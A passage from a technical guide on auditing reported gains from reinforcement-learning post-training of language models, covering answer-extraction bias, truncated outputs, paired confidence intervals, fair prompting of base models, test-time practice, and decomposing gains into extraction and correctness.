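With chains of 16 or 32 papers, Luna and the two larger Qwen3.5 models answered no every time. GPT-5.6 Sol found only 15% of the existing chains at 16 papers and 5% at 32. Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to answer yes. At 32 papers, it was right on every question whose correct answer was yes, but on only 36% of those whose correct answer was no.

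Always answering no scored about 50% here because Tran and Saparov built the test with nearly equal numbers of yes and no answers. Many tests are less balanced. Suppose the correct answer is no on 60% of questions. A base model that picks yes or no at random scores 50%, and a trained model scores 60%, 10 points higher, just by always saying no. A score should therefore beat both 1/m and the score from always giving the most common correct answer.

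A simple check is to group the questions by correct answer, calculate accuracy within each group, and average the results. In this example both models get 50%, since the trained model is right on all the "no" questions and none of the "yes" questions. The same calculation works for option letters. It can also catch bias introduced by the extractor, for example by the rule described earlier that may read the English article "a" as option A.

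Averaging scores across question types can hide this kind of fallback. *GraphNIAH* also has counting questions, which a guess would get right less than 1% of the time. Guessing on an equal mix of counting, yes/no and multiple-choice questions would score about 25%. Luna scored 37% overall with 16 papers in the chain and 34% with 32, but its whole advantage over guessing came from the multiple-choice questions. It got no counting question right and did no better than guessing on yes/no questions.

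### Outputs cut off by the token limit

Many answers are missing because the harness stopped the model at the token limit, before it gave a final answer. The harness marks these questions wrong even if the working was correct up to that point.

Base models are especially prone to having their outputs cut off by the token limit because they often don't stop after answering. Lyu allowed 2,048 new tokens per question, and Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and their trained successors reached that limit on 61% to 86% of questions. These four models come without a chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply.

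Outputs cut off by the token limit can badly distort a comparison. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the limit on 98.7% of questions, and the fixed extractor found an answer in only 3.6% to 9.2% of its out-of-domain multiple-choice outputs, depending on the benchmark and prompt. For the successor trained by Open-Reasoner-Zero, the range was 81.8% to 98.0%. On a four-option test, the base model could not have scored above 9.2% even if every answer found was correct, while the trained model would have scored at least 20% by guessing. Lyu left this pair out of all pooled results for this reason and because the two models use different chat templates. Users still benefit when a model finishes its answers more often.

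An output can reach the token limit and still contain an answer. For Mistral-7B and its successor, the fixed extractor found answers in at least half of each model's outputs on every out-of-domain multiple-choice test, so some outputs must have contained an answer before the cut. A base model may answer the question, then invent another and answer that too, in which case an extractor that takes the last answer may record the answer to the invented question. An auditor should therefore count the cut-off outputs that contain no answer and read a few that do contain one.

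The token limit may instead hide a gain if training makes a model's reasoning longer, because a limit that suited the base model may cut off the trained one. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, lowered the limit for three models that reason at length and found that accuracy dropped on three mathematics benchmarks, more on some than others. Limits in the releases they surveyed ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

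Raising the limit won't make every unfinished output correct. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that responses close to a 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong. Among finished responses, longer ones were also more likely to be wrong, probably because models write more on harder questions. Excluding unfinished outputs from the score would therefore favor whichever model has more of them.

If a share u of outputs reached the token limit without an answer, the accuracy without a limit lies between the measured accuracy and that accuracy plus u. Suppose the base model scores 40% with u at 20%, and the trained model scores 52% with u at 2%. The reported gain is 12 points, but the gain without a limit could be anywhere from −8 to +14 points. The auditor can narrow this range by rerunning only the unfinished questions with a higher limit.

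Another option is to compare the models only on questions that both finished within the token limit. Lyu did this to test whether the limit explained why base models boxed fewer answers. Among all outputs with a readable answer, 26.6% from base models and 58.3% from trained models contained a box. On questions where neither model reached the limit, the figures were 34.7% and 81.9%. The difference grew, so the limit was not the cause. This method is better for studying format than for measuring accuracy, because the questions that both models finish are likely to be easier.

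### Which gains exceed the noise

Even when the harness reads every answer, the two scores depend on which questions are in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). If two models are tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

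A base model and its trained successor normally answer the same questions, and this makes the comparison more precise. If both find the same questions easy, much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Miller therefore recommends working with the difference on each question. When answers are simply right or wrong, let b be the share of questions that only the trained model gets right, and c the share that only the base model gets right. Then

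gain = b − c

standard error of the gain = √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

Suppose b is 15% and c is 10%, so the gain is 5 points. With 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.2475/500), or 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 0.6 to 9.4 points and just excludes zero. If the base score is 50% and the trained score 55%, the formula for separate samples gives a standard error of 3.2 points, and the interval would include zero. With 30 questions and the same b and c, the interval runs from about −13 to +23 points.

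| Same shares of disagreement, b = 15% and c = 10% | 500 questions | 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gain | 2.2 points | 9.1 points |
| Half-width of the 95% interval | 4.4 points | 17.8 points |
| True gain that the test would detect 80% of the time | about 6 points | about 25 points |

The last row uses Miller's rule that the smallest gain that can be detected reliably is about 2.8 standard errors. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a 3-point difference this reliably takes about 969 questions, which is more than many evaluations use.

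When few answers change, it is better to count them directly. If training had no effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Five changes would all go in the same direction by chance 1 time in 16. Six would do so 1 time in 32, which is below the usual 5% threshold. So with one answer per question, a gain of fewer than six questions cannot be statistically significant. Six questions is 1.2 points on a 500-question test and 20 points on a 30-question test. The 1.0-point ARC-Challenge gain under Qwen2.5-Math's extractor is therefore indistinguishable from zero.

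Pairing the answers by question changes the conclusion in one *GraphNIAH* comparison. When Tran and Saparov raised Luna's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on 100 questions rose from 38% to 48%. Both runs used the same questions, and ten answers changed from wrong to right while none changed from right to wrong. Chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about 1 time in 500. The formula for separate samples doesn't account for the pairing and gives a standard error of 7 points for the difference, so by that formula the rise could be luck.

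Sampling adds another source of noise, because in most evaluations models generate text partly at random. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. The problem is worst on small tests such as AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, where one answer is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo successor ten times each on AIME 2024. The averages were 20.7% and 22.7%, with standard deviations between runs of 3.8 and 5.2 points. On the 500 questions of MATH500, the same two models averaged 64.3% and 76.9% over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.8 points. Only the MATH500 gain clearly exceeds the variation between runs.

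Repeating a test reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the noise from the choice of questions. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that ten answers per question instead of one would cut the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats would lower it only slightly. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller by combining paired questions with repeated answers.

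Published error bars may also be too narrow. Questions about the same reading passage are not independent, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the correct standard errors are roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

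A small standard error does not rule out missing answers as the cause of a gain. The model that knows nothing rises from 10% to 25% because the harness starts to parse all its answers. With 500 questions, that gain is more than six standard errors from zero, and a larger test would make it look even more certain.

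## Giving the base model a fair test: prompts, examples and task practice

Even with a good answer extractor and a large test, a reported gain can be too big because the evaluator gave the base model a poor prompt or settings. A base model's score depends heavily on how the question is presented, while the trained model often gets questions in the same form as those it was trained on. An auditor needs to find out what text and settings each model received, and whether the base model could have scored higher without post-training.

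### What has to match

| Setting | What it does | How it can inflate the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | states the question and how to answer it | the trained model has practised on this wording |
| Chat template | marks off the user's message from the reply | the base model may not know the markers |
| System message | gives standing instructions before the user's message | only one model may receive a request for the right format |
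| Worked examples | show solved questions before the real one | without them, the base model has to guess the format |
| Temperature | sets how randomly the model picks each token; at zero it takes the likeliest | the value may suit only the trained model |
| Token limit | caps the length of the output | the base model may not finish in time |

A fair test also gives both models the same number of attempts. Tu and colleagues list mismatched budgets among their reasons for doubting headline RLVR gains. If a harness takes the majority answer from 16 attempts by the trained model but gives the base model only one attempt, part of the gain comes from the extra attempts.

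Some of these settings are easy to overlook. Lyu gave every model the same two prompts at temperature zero, one that asked for a boxed answer and a plain one that did not. But the template of Qwen2.5-Math-7B adds a default system message that also asks for a boxed answer, so this model and its successors received that request even with the plain prompt. The comparison was still matched, because both models in each pair received the message, but nobody could have detected it from the user prompt alone. An auditor should print the complete text that reaches each model.

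Matching the settings does not remove a format gain. In Lyu's pooled results, the format share was 86% with the plain prompt and still 79% with the prompt that asked for a boxed answer, because the trained models followed that request more often than the base models did.

### Identical settings or each model's best

An evaluator can give both models the same settings, or give each model the settings under which it does best.

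If both models are tested with identical settings, only their weights differ, so the cause of a gain is clearer. The evaluator also has fewer ways to favour one model. The result is useful to anyone who wants to swap a new model into existing software without changing anything else.

Whichever prompt format an evaluator uses for both the base and post-trained models, it may put one of them at a disadvantage. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared three formats: a mathematics prompt inside the model's chat template, the template with no added instructions, and the bare question. Instruction-tuned models did best with the first format and lost accuracy without the template, while base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without it.

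Testing each model under its best settings shows whether training achieved anything that a better prompt could not. If four worked examples lift the base model to the trained model's score, training wasn't necessary to reach that score. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend this approach for temperature and top_p (a setting that excludes unlikely tokens), with both tuned for each model and then kept fixed across tasks.

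Choosing the setting with the highest score can overstate a model's performance. If an evaluator runs ten equally good settings once each, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true average. Runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so luck alone would add about 6 points. This can hide a real gain if the evaluator tunes settings only for the base model, or create a false one if the evaluator tunes them only for the trained model. Evaluators should try the same number of settings for each model and choose among them using questions that are not in the final test.

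Testing both models under the same default settings is enough to show that one is more useful without any tuning of its settings. But a claim that training improved reasoning is about what the model can do, so the base model should be tested under its best settings. Running both models under both sets of settings takes little extra work and shows whether the gain depends on the prompt.

### One protocol for many models

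Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much the same model's score can vary between evaluations. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during sampling. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on AMC 2023, a competition set with 40 questions. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top_p moved them by up to 8. Switching to a different computing cluster changed one model's AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. Two evaluation packages agreed on one model's score but gave another model 22.2% and 17.7%.

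They then re-evaluated published models with one package and one type of hardware, averaging several runs and tuning the sampling settings for each method. The table shows the earlier SimpleRL-Zoo comparison alongside other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% | 22.7% | 10.7% |
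| LIMR | 76.5% | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4% | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 82.9% | 15.7% | 10.7% |

Under a common evaluation protocol, SimpleRL-Zoo, LIMR and Oat-Zero, all trained with reinforcement learning, beat the base model by 12 to 15 points on MATH500. These gains did not carry over to AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the base model. LIMR gained 10 points on AIME 2024 but scored slightly below the base model on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older benchmarks, though AIME has only 30 questions a year, so its results are weak evidence about any single model.

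Further reinforcement learning did much less for models that could already reason at length. The three Open-RS models were trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that had learned from a stronger model's solutions, and their reported gains were 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the re-evaluation, the starting model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and the Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, differences that are all within the noise. Of the models trained from the same starting model, only DeepScaleR gained significantly across benchmarks. It scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 28.7% and 22.3% for the starting model.

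A shared protocol can still be unfair to a base model. In this re-evaluation, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% on MATH500, against 57.5% for its instruction-tuned version. Almost all of the base model's outputs hit the token limit in Lyu's tests, so the 3.3% probably reflects its failure to finish or format answers more than its mathematical ability.

### Seven papers with low base scores

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, about seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. Several of the papers reported large gains from training that seemed too weak to teach anything, such as training on a single example or rewarding a model for its own confidence. Chandak et al. explained the gains by arguing that most of the papers had tested the base model badly.

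Chandak and colleagues compared each paper's base-model score with the one in Qwen's official release or in the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which Prabhu also co-wrote. They did not run any models themselves. Most papers reported base scores well below these reference scores. In quite a few cases, even the trained model scored below the base model's reference score, so better prompting and sampling settings would have improved the score more than the training did.

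Where a paper disclosed its settings, the essay suggested what had gone wrong. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* summarizes the suspected faults:

- The paper that used entropy as a reward tested the base model on GSM8K in a format that the model did not follow. With boxed answers, the base model outscored the trained one.
- Very low temperatures held back the base models in the paper on training with one example and in another on minimizing entropy.
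- The developers of Intuitor, which rewards a model's certainty, gave the base model no worked examples.
- The evaluation of VeriFree, a method that trains without an answer checker, used a temperature of zero, against the advice in Qwen3's documentation.
- A paper on self-training reported unusually low scores before training, probably because of its sampling settings or prompt.

In the seventh paper, *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and with several faulty ones, including random rewards. The base model scored 49.4% on MATH500 in their evaluation and 64.3% in the re-evaluation. The table shows which scores are available.

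| | Setup in *Spurious Rewards* | Setup in the re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.4% | 64.3% |
| Trained with correct rewards | 78.5% | no score |

The gain is 29.1 points within the first column, but it falls to 14.2 points if the base score comes from the second. A model that Shao and colleagues rewarded only for writing a box reached 63.2%, which is below the base score in the second column.

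One reader of the essay objected that this subtraction mixes two setups. A better harness might add 15 points to every model, including the trained one, which would leave the gain at about 29 points. The reader also found 49% believable for the base model, because Qwen's own paper reports only 55.4% with four worked examples. The authors replied that the 55.4% is for the full MATH test set, not the 500 questions in MATH500, and that two other papers had also measured about 64% on MATH500. They agreed that testing all the models in one setup would be ideal, but as far as they knew, the trained models from the seven papers had not been released. They mainly argued that if different sampling settings can raise the score just as training does, the rise is poor evidence of better reasoning. The reader concluded that the papers had not provided enough evidence for their claims, not that the claims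 were false.

That conclusion seems right for the seven papers as a group. For training with correct rewards, though, we can get a good idea of the missing score from the re-evaluation. If the better setup added the same 15 points to the trained model, it would score about 93%. The three models in the re-evaluation that had learned from similar rewards scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. Although they are different models, their scores make 93% look very unlikely, and the real gain is probably about half of the 29 points. There is no such comparison for the weaker rewards.

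### How much a prompt can do

The base score in *Spurious Rewards* was low even though Shao and colleagues used a reasonable default prompt, Qwen's official system message with no further instructions. They also found that the model was very sensitive to its prompt. Their *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that adding "Let's solve this using Python." raised the untrained model's score by 15.0 points, to about 64%. Surrounding the question with meaningless placeholder text raised it by 19.4 points, to about 69%. The placeholder text beat the prompts from SimpleRL-Zoo and from the re-evaluation, so even 64.3% was not the base model's best score.

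At 69%, the base model scores within 10 points of the model trained on correct rewards and within 2 points of the one trained on random rewards. The two trained models might also have done better with another prompt, but Spurious Rewards reports that its findings hold across several prompts. The team has since released its models, so other researchers can now run the missing comparisons.

A prompt can improve how a model solves a problem as well as how it formats the answer. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered MATH500 questions, about 65% of its solutions contained Python code, although it had no means of running the code. Shao and colleagues found that 60.9% of these solutions were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. Asking for Python may therefore raise the score by changing how the model works through the problem. An extractor could not recover that gain from the original outputs, because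 the answers themselves would have improved, but the model would still have had the ability before post-training.

The debate has narrowed since 2025 but has not ended. In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues suggested that RLVR was somehow bringing out useful reasoning from pretraining. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without really improving capability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025) also reports that changing the prompt format can substantially shift these models' baseline. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) still treats the cause of the random-reward gains as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts.

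### Letting both models practise first

A good prompt gives only limited help to a model that has never seen the task, so a stronger control is to give every model the same practice before the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, arguing that one model family can look better than another just because its training included more material like the test. When they corrected for this by fine-tuning all the models on the same task data, most reported cases of abilities that emerge suddenly in larger models disappeared.

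Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, then tested it on the usual test questions. They measured how closely any two benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 without practice to 0.76 with it. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of model pairs before practice and 88% after.

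Extractors can't explain most of this change, because 22 of the 24 benchmarks compared the likelihoods of fixed answers. Unequal preparation evidently affects scores even when no program has to extract an answer.

Equal practice also brought related models closer together. In one question-answering ranking, the base model Gemma-2-9B came first and its instruction-tuned version came 17th. After practice, they came first and second. The direct test had made post-training look harmful here, so unequal preparation can lead to understating the gains from post-training as well as overstating them.

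Zhang and colleagues say the result measures a model's potential, meaning what it can achieve after adaptation, and recommend direct testing to decide whether a model is ready to use. Equal practice may also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, equal practice leads to a stable outcome in which the ranking reflects the models' underlying quality. Ordinary benchmarks have no such stable outcome.

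The practical obstacle is that many benchmarks have no training data, and the choice of substitute can change the score considerably. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the same small Qwen model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

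### Practice without an answer key

Wang and Heckel avoid this problem with a two-stage method that lets each model practise on the benchmark's own questions, almost entirely without their answers.

The first stage trains the model on a single question with a known answer. For MATH500, this was a randomly chosen problem of the lowest difficulty. The model attempts the question 32 times per step, and reinforcement learning rewards the correct attempts. This is meant to teach the model what a complete, readable answer looks like.

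In the second stage, the model practises on the whole benchmark without an answer key. Each time a question comes up, the model attempts it 32 times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it. The stage lasts 300 steps with four questions per step, so on a benchmark of 500 questions the model sees each question two or three times.

The method is fairly quick and stable. On GSM8K with a small model, practice and testing together took 6.6 times as long as testing alone, compared with about 32 times for ordinary fine-tuning. Changing the single example moved the MATH500 score by less than 1 point. But majority voting needs answers that a program can compare, so the method does not suit tasks such as writing code.

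The main experiment tested the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models and a range of models trained from them, including SimpleRL-Zoo, LIMR and Oat-Zero. The benchmarks were MATH500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems. At 7 billion parameters, the trained models' published scores averaged 27.07 points above the base model's. After all the models had practised, the average gap was close to zero, and the base model beat several trained ones.

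The results were similar for a version of Llama-3.2-3B and its successor, Oat-Zero-3B.

| | MATH500, published | MATH500, after practice | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6% | 40.52% | 0.1% | 9.59% |
| Oat-Zero-3B | 50.0% | 46.27% | 14.7% | 12.53% |
| Gap, in points | 49.4 | 5.75 | 14.6 | 2.94 |

The score of 0.6% must understate the base model's ability at mathematics, since one worked problem and some unmarked practice raised it to 40%. But the gap between the base and trained models narrowed partly because the trained model scored lower after practice than in the original paper. Against the trained model's published scores, the practised base model is still 9.5 points behind on MATH500 and 5.1 on OlympiadBench. Even the smaller gap of 2.94 points on OlympiadBench after practice means that the trained model solved about 30%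 more problems than the base model.

Wang and Heckel took the scores before practice from earlier papers but measured the scores after practice themselves, so the harness and prompt changed along with the practice. The essay's reader objected to the same kind of mixed comparison. Under the common protocol of Hochlehnert and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 12 to 15 points, so a large part of the 27-point gap might have disappeared without any practice.

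### What the practice may have taught

Wang and Heckel conclude that many published gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Their best evidence is an exception, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a much stronger model's solutions and stayed ahead of the base model after both had practised. So a large enough difference in ability can remain after practice.

They also checked whether models were just learning the test questions. They trained several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves, and the scores were almost the same. This rules out memorized answers as the main cause, but a model that had learned more general mathematical skills would also score similarly on both halves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2026) that reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions raises the test score nearly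 as much as training on the test questions.

The main weakness is that practice changes the base model's weights in much the same way as the training under study. Suppose one pupil takes an algebra course and another does a week of algebra exercises just before the exam. If they get the same mark, the course may still have taught more than exam technique, because the exercises may have taught algebra too.

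The reward in the second stage carries information about mathematics. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 64 answers per MATH500 question from a small Qwen model and found that the most frequent answers were mostly correct, so majority voting works as a slightly unreliable answer key. Shao and colleagues found that rewards based on majority votes raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 27.1 points, almost as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. They also found that models already trained with reinforcement learning gained little from more of it. If practice gives the base model most of the improvement that the trained model got from RLVR, and barely improves the trained model, the gap between them will close regardless of what RLVR taught.

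When Wang and Heckel ran the two stages separately, majority voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500 more than the single example did. If the base model had lacked only the answer format, one example should have supplied most of the gain.

A likely explanation is that rewarding the majority answer makes the model more reliable. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 40% of attempts and spreads the rest over many wrong answers. The right answer wins the vote, and training can push its share towards 100%. If a wrong answer is more common than the right one, training rewards the wrong answer instead. Training therefore mostly strengthens what the model already tends to do, although practice on easier questions might also help with harder ones. If this explanation is right, the closed gap is evidence against new reasoning in most of the trained models, but it does not show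 that their gains came only from format or familiarity.

Recall may have contributed to gains on the older benchmarks. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Practice could make such a model better at recalling solutions it saw in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that on newly generated calculation problems, which the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random and incorrect rewards added little or nothing.

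Practice can also fail badly when a model starts without understanding the task. Wang and Heckel tried majority voting alone on a clinical benchmark with four possible diagnoses. Qwen2.5-1.5B diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25.0%, the chance level. With one example of each diagnosis first, practice worked, raising Gemma-3-1B from 21.9% to 42.3%. For one multiple-choice test, Wang and Heckel rotated the answer options in the first stage to keep the model from learning to favour one letter.

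These experiments do not directly test transfer, because they compared base and trained models only on mathematics, the subject of the training. A test of transfer would need practice that teaches the form of the task but little of its content. For example, a base model and its mathematics-trained successor could both practise on multiple-choice history questions and then take a multiple-choice law test. If the practice removed the trained model's lead in law, mathematics training would have helped with law no more than some practice with multiple-choice questions. If the lead remained, differences in familiarity with the format would be a much less likely explanation.

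## Splitting a gain by rescoring saved outputs

Training a base model on the answer format changes its weights, so it may teach the model more than the format. Rescoring leaves both the base and post-trained models unchanged. An auditor saves both models' outputs, scores them with two answer extractors, and compares the gain measured with each. Any difference between the gains comes from the extractors, because the text is the same.

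### The procedure

1. Choose the questions and fix them before either model answers.
2. Give both models every question with the same prompt and settings, and save the complete outputs.
3. Score both sets of outputs with the harness's own extractor and subtract the base model's accuracy from the trained model's. This is the reported gain.
4. Score the same outputs with the fixed extractor and subtract again. This is the fixed-extractor gain.
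5. Subtract the second gain from the first to get the format gain, and divide that by the reported gain to get the format share.

In the earlier ARC-Challenge example, this gives a format gain of 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points and a format share of 20.8/30.6, or 68%.

The auditor should also write the fixed extractor's rules before seeing how they affect the gain, because small changes in the rules can change the share. Lyu stored a digital fingerprint of the question file with each set of outputs, so anyone can check that both models answered the same questions. Producing the 192 sets of outputs in the main study took about 30 GPU-hours. Everything after that ran on a laptop, with no retraining.

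Rescoring can't show what a model would have written if its output had continued. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) rescored saved runs of AI agents and had this problem wherever the harness had stopped an agent at its first invalid action. The same problem arises when an output reached the token limit before giving an answer.

### What the fixed extractor reads

For multiple-choice questions, Lyu's fixed extractor looks for an option letter in six positions, in this order:

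1. alone inside `\boxed{}`, with or without parentheses
2. inside a `\text{}` command within the box
3. after "answer is", "the answer is" or "the correct answer is"
4. after "Answer:"
5. on a line that contains only the letter
6. after "option" or "choice"

The extractor stops at the first position on the list that occurs in the output, and if that position occurs more than once, it takes the last occurrence. The base model's sentence "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." has no box, so the extractor uses the third position on the list and returns B. This order can also cause mistakes. If a model boxes B, then revises its answer and ends with "Answer: C", the extractor still returns B.

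For multiple-choice questions, the extractor accepts a letter only if it labels one of the question's options and is not directly followed by another letter, so it returns nothing for "the answer is Because". For free-form answers, it takes the contents of the last box. If there is no box, it takes the text after the last "the answer is" or "final answer is", and if neither phrase appears, it takes the text after the last "answer:".

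If none of these rules finds an answer, the extractor returns nothing, and the question counts as wrong. The extractor never removes a question from the test, because skipping hard questions would raise a model's accuracy.

An extractor that guesses would cause a different problem, because it sometimes credits a model that never answered. Lyu's pilot included a permissive extractor that accepted whatever followed "answer is" or an equals sign. It found an answer in 10.0% of the base model's outputs and 4.2% of the trained model's, though those outputs stated none.

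The extractor also has to choose one answer without using the key. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, the relaxed scorer checks up to five candidates from each output, including the last line and the whole response, and gives credit if any of them passes. On a multiple-choice test, a model that boxed B and wrote C on the last line could be marked correct whether the key is B or C. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) avoids this by extracting a single candidate before comparing it with the key.

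### When the fixed extractor favours one model

Like any extractor, the fixed one can detect a higher fraction of one model's correct answers than of the other's. If that fraction is higher for the trained model, the fixed-extractor gain will be too high and the format share too low.

*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) found such an imbalance among agents that write database queries. Agents given a required answer format depended least on lenient scoring, because the others improvised a format. Training on one answer format can create the same imbalance between a base model and the trained model.

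Lyu measured the effect of replacing the fixed extractor with the pilot's permissive one. The outputs came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo successor on 500 MMLU questions, where the measured gain was 31.8 points with a box-only extractor.

| Second extractor | Base outputs with an answer | Trained outputs with an answer | Gain it measured | Format share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 80.4% | 99.8% | 14.2 points | 55% |
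| Fixed | 93.4% | 96.0% | 3.8 points | 88% |

Despite its looser patterns, the permissive extractor found fewer of the base model's answers. It therefore gave the trained model an extra 10.4 points and cut the format share from 0.88 to 0.55. The ARC-Challenge case has a milder form of the same fault. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 outputs but only 7 of the trained model's, so the 68% share is probably too low.

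An auditor should report the extraction rate for both models next to any format share. A gap of 19 points, as in the first row, is a strong warning that the extractor may be unfair, although similar rates do not prove that it is fair.

### Separating extraction from correctness

The fixed-extractor gain can still include a gain from stating an answer more often, and a second split separates this from a gain in correctness. Let q be the extraction rate and u the conditional accuracy. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, write a model's score as

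accuracy = q × u.

This is exact, because a question counts as correct only if the extractor finds an answer and that answer is right. If the base model has q₀ and u₀ and the trained model has q₁ and u₁, the gain is q₁u₁ − q₀u₀. It splits into two parts:

gain = (q₁ − q₀) × (u₀ + u₁)/2 + (u₁ − u₀) × (q₀ + q₁)/2.

The first part is the change in extraction rate times the average conditional accuracy. The second is the change in conditional accuracy times the average extraction rate. If we multiply out both parts and add them, the mixed terms q₁u₀ and q₀u₁ cancel, which leaves q₁u₁ − q₀u₀.

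Suppose training raises the extraction rate from 0.60 to 0.95 and the conditional accuracy from 0.70 to 0.72.

| | Base model | Trained model | Change | Average | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction rate, q | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.775 | 0.35 × 0.71 = 24.85 points |
| Conditional accuracy, u | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.02 × 0.775 = 1.55 points |
| Accuracy, q × u | 42.0% | 68.4% | 26.4 points | | 26.4 points |

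The formula comes from demography. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa wanted to know how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from their age structures and how much came from different death rates at the same age. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) explain in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that she weighted each part by the average of the two populations. Bergeron-Boucher, Oeppen and colleagues (2019) note in *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* that the method works whenever one quantity is the product of two others.

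Using averages as weights is a convention. If we used the base model's values instead, extraction would contribute 0.35 × 0.70 = 24.5 points and correctness 0.02 × 0.60 = 1.2 points. The remaining 0.7 points come from both quantities rising together. Kitagawa also had a version that reports this remainder separately, while the midpoint formula splits it equally between the two parts. The choice hardly matters here, but it can when both changes are large.

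With a box-only extractor, the gain in Lyu's MMLU pilot was 18.0 points, of which 5.6 were format gain. The midpoint formula, applied to the rates given earlier, attributes 11.8 of the remaining 12.4 points to stating an answer more often and 0.6 to higher conditional accuracy. A reader who saw only the 31% format share might have concluded that most of the gain came from better answers.

This interpretation requires q to come from the fixed extractor. If q came from the box-only extractor, a rise in q would include both answers that the base model already gave outside the box and answers that it never gave.

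The same formula can also split a loss. In the small Llama-3.1-8B pilot, accuracy fell by 19 points after training. The fixed extractor found answers in 80 of the base model's 100 outputs and 53 of the trained model's. The lower extraction rate accounts for −20.1 points and higher conditional accuracy for +1.1.

### Following each question

Because the two conditional accuracies are computed on different sets of questions, comparing them can hide a real improvement. In the worked example, suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the base model answers only the 600 easiest, getting 420 right. The trained model answers the same 600 and gets 500 right. It also answers 350 harder questions and gets 184 right. Its conditional accuracy is 684/950, or 72%, only 2 points above the base model's, because the harder questions lower its average. On the 600 questions that both models answered, accuracy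 rose from 70% to 83%.

Conversely, if the base model wrote readable answers mainly to hard questions, its conditional accuracy would be too low, and training that only made its answers to easy questions readable would seem to improve correctness.

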